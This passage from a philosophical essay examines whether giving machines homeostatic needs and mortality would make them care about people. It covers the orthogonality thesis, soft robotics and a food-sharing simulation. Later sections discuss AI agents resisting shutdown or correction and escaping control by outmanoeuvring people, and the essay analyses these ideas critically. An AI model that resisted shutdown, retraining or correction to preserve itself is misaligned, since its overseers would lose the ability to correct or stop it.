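Cannon's view seems to conflict with the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom (2012) introduced in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is right, a machine could plan far better than us and still have making paperclips as its only final goal, so we can't rely on intelligence to make a machine kind.

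The two views are mostly about different things. Bostrom denies that intelligence determines goals, while Cannon claims that a being's way of existing does. In a passage quoted in *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, Bostrom says that a member of an intelligent social species might feel loyalty to its group and resent free-riders, whereas an artificial mind needn't care about either. Cannon could take this as a reason to build a mind like the social animal's. The same post points out that the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and that inferring from it that a hostile AI is likely is a mistake.

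A strict enactivist might still reject the thesis for goals that are a system's own, arguing that such goals have to come from what keeps the system going. That would rule out a being whose only goal was paperclips, unless making paperclips somehow sustained it, but not a machine that pursued paperclips very competently because someone had told it to.

Cannon had already criticised how people use the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) examine an argument that combines this thesis with the premise that AI may become superintelligent and escape our control. They think the premise is about general intelligence, while the thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. If so, the argument equivocates and its conclusion doesn't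 follow. But skill at finding means may be all a machine needs to escape control, since it could use that skill to outmanoeuvre people without reconsidering its goal. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

### Robots with something to protect

Engineers and neuroscientists have proposed more definite ways to give a machine needs. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, complain that researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They think an intelligent machine should have its own "meta-goal of self-preservation" and meet it through homeostasis, keeping its body's state within safe limits. In animals with minds, they say, feelings express how well this is going. A machine that regulated itself similarly might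 acquire a source of motivation and something like feelings with which to evaluate what it does.

They look to soft robotics for a suitable body. Engineers have made flexible electronic skin that detects where it is damaged, and soft materials that repair themselves. A robot made of these materials could sense degrees of damage, whereas a rigid robot tends to work normally until something breaks. The soft robot's condition would then affect how well it could look after itself, although it still wouldn't make its own parts as a cell does.

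Damasio has since received a US patent for a version of the idea, according to *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article by Crable from Damasio's university. A program would treat certain internal variables as its "health" and try to keep them balanced. Undesired actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. But somebody has to decide which actions are undesired and connect them to the variables, which is what Cannon wanted to avoid. For example, making a machine lose "health" whenever it lies is the same as penalizing it for lying.

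Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to explain how regard for others could arise without anyone adding it. Their group, which includes Damasio, builds on a proposal from 2023 that vulnerability is a route to artificial empathy. They want agents with two features. The surroundings must be able to change an agent's sensors, motors or way of choosing actions, so that a hungry agent might start to lose its sight, for example. And some states must be final, with nobody to reset the agent if it reaches one. From there they argue roughly as follows:

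1. An agent that can die, and that acts to go on living for a long time, has to keep many options open.
2. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, so it often pays to keep them safe and able to act.
3. The agent doesn't fully control even its own body, so the line between itself and a reliable partner isn't sharp. It may come to include the partner in what it looks after.

The second step gives the agent a reason to help only while helping benefits it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) takes up Samuel Butler's suggestion that machines might treat us kindly because they would depend on us. In its model, dependence can favour behaviour that benefits humans, provided that AI systems need people to restore them after failures and people prefer to restore the well-behaved ones. If the AI population is autonomous enough, however, it can keep growing while the human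 population declines.

The third step is also doubtful. A farmer may depend for years on a reliable ox that works well with him, and still slaughter it when it gets old. An agent that cares for whatever is reliable might also try to make people more predictable, which they may not want.

### Sharing food

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man test whether having needs is enough to make an agent help another. Their simulation is based on capuchin monkeys, which will share food with a neighbour through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can't reach it. Each has either high or low energy. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it eats. The Possessor can eat or pass food to the Partner.

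As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the Possessor gets a reward when its drive falls. The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. In some runs, Yoshida and Man coupled the two agents by adding half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's:

*D* = *D*(Possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(Partner)

Suppose that the Possessor has high energy and the Partner has low energy. One can work out the average drives after the next step from these figures:

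| The Possessor's choice | Its own drive | The Partner's drive | Coupled drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.55 |
| Passes the food | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

If only its own drive counts, the Possessor does better by eating, even though it is already full, because passing the food carries a small risk of becoming hungry. If the two agents are coupled, so that the Partner's drive counts half as much as the Possessor's own, the Possessor does better by passing the food. If both agents are low, the coupled Possessor does better by feeding itself first, because its own drive counts for more.

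Accordingly, the trained Possessor rarely passed food without the coupling, and letting it observe the Partner's energy made no real difference. In a harder version, it had to carry the food along a short corridor and infer the Partner's energy from an outward "expression". Pairs survived for about 350 steps when the Possessor could only infer the need, about 2,150 when it had only the coupling, and 2,600 to 2,800 when it had both.

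This counts against the idea that similar needs lead to shared values. The two agents had the same need, and one could see that the other was starving, but it helped only when the researchers made the other's need part of its own. The 2024 version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, concludes that helping seems to require some motivation beyond an agent's own homeostasis. The coupling also doesn't require the helper to have needs. If only the Partner's drive counted, the Possessor would still feed the Partner whenever it was hungry.

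The Possessor's own needs also helped it read the Partner's expression, which it learned to do by learning how its own expression changed with its energy. When Yoshida and Man skipped this training, the pairs with both coupling and observation lasted only about 1,100 to 1,200 steps. But the method worked because both agents expressed their energy in exactly the same way, so a robot wouldn't learn much about a nurse's tiredness from its own low battery.

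The experiment only partly tests what Christov-Moore and colleagues propose. The simulation restarted whenever either agent starved, so by their definition neither was mortal. A well-fed Possessor also gained nothing more by staying well fed, so it lost nothing when the Partner's death ended the run. An agent that depended on its partner might have learned to help without any coupling, though perhaps only for its own benefit.

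Christov-Moore and colleagues cite more encouraging simulations. In one, an agent tried to keep its possible future actions and situations as varied as it could, and it gave up some of its freedom so that a "pet" could move around more. It had no explicit goal of helping, but the designers had included the pet's states among those it tried to keep varied. In another, agents that used the state of their bodies to switch between behaviours did better than standard learners, especially in complex surroundings. Work on physical robots has also begun. *Artificial consciousness* describes a robot in which Minoru Asada installed a model of the nervous system's response to pain, as a step towards empathy. None of these results comes close to showing that a capable machine with needs would care about people.

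### Switching it off

Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" means that a machine with almost any goal has some reason to avoid being switched off. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) likewise explains self-protective behaviour in current AI agents by their pursuit of ordinary tasks, without assuming a survival instinct. A machine that needed to preserve itself would have a further reason to stay on, which would remain after the coffee was delivered and Russell's machine had no more reason to keep running.

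Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a machine powerful enough to reshape the world but with no stake in it may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable machine may accept correction more readily because it shares our priorities. The first worry is reasonable, but they have no evidence about which danger is greater. The second reply assumes that the machine would share our priorities even about whether to switch it off, which is where they are most likely to differ.

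They also expect mortal agents to be cautious about anything irreversible, such as destroying a forest. That caution would be valuable in a powerful machine. But they define the passage into a final state as *infinitely* irreversible, so for such an agent nothing would be worse than being switched off for good. Engineers could reduce this problem by making most shutdowns temporary and letting the machine learn that it wakes up again, as people learn about sleep. It would still have a reason to resist being scrapped.

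*Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes the opposite, building an advanced AI that puts no value on its own continuation and can't treat its existence as something to adjust in its plans. Like Masumori and Ikegami, it attributes models' self-preservation mainly to human writing, in which case further training might remove it. A robot would still need to recharge its battery, but it could follow a rule for this that people can suspend.

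### What people would owe it

A machine with a need of its own wouldn't automatically count morally. The bacteria that make insulin have such a need, but people don't generally think it's wrong for a company to kill them. The moral question arises mainly if the machine can feel, and Man and Damasio hope to build machines with equivalents to feeling.

Suppose a care home buys a robot that feels something like pain when its battery is low. A nurse who forgot to plug it in would hurt it, and the manager would need a better reason to scrap it than the price of a new one. People would have a moral reason to keep the robot running even when it might be safer to stop it.

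The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that could produce artificial consciousness, because a conscious machine might suffer. *Artificial consciousness* reports a more hopeful suggestion, that engineers might build a conscious system whose experience resembled a calm meditative state. This would be hard to combine with Christov-Moore and colleagues' design, which uses stress to signal that the agent's way of coping is failing. Perhaps a signal could serve this purpose without causing pain, but nobody knows how to test for that.

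Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, objects even to training models to think that their welfare matters, which he said would make them "extremely difficult to control" (interview reported in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*, 2026). In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he gives language models' lack of any drive to survive and keep stable as one reason to think they aren't conscious, and he wants AI to remain without motivations of its own. His warning is about what models learn to say and believe about themselves, which developers can change by training them differently. But if a robot really needed to keep itself going, telling it that its welfare didn't matter wouldn't remove the need.
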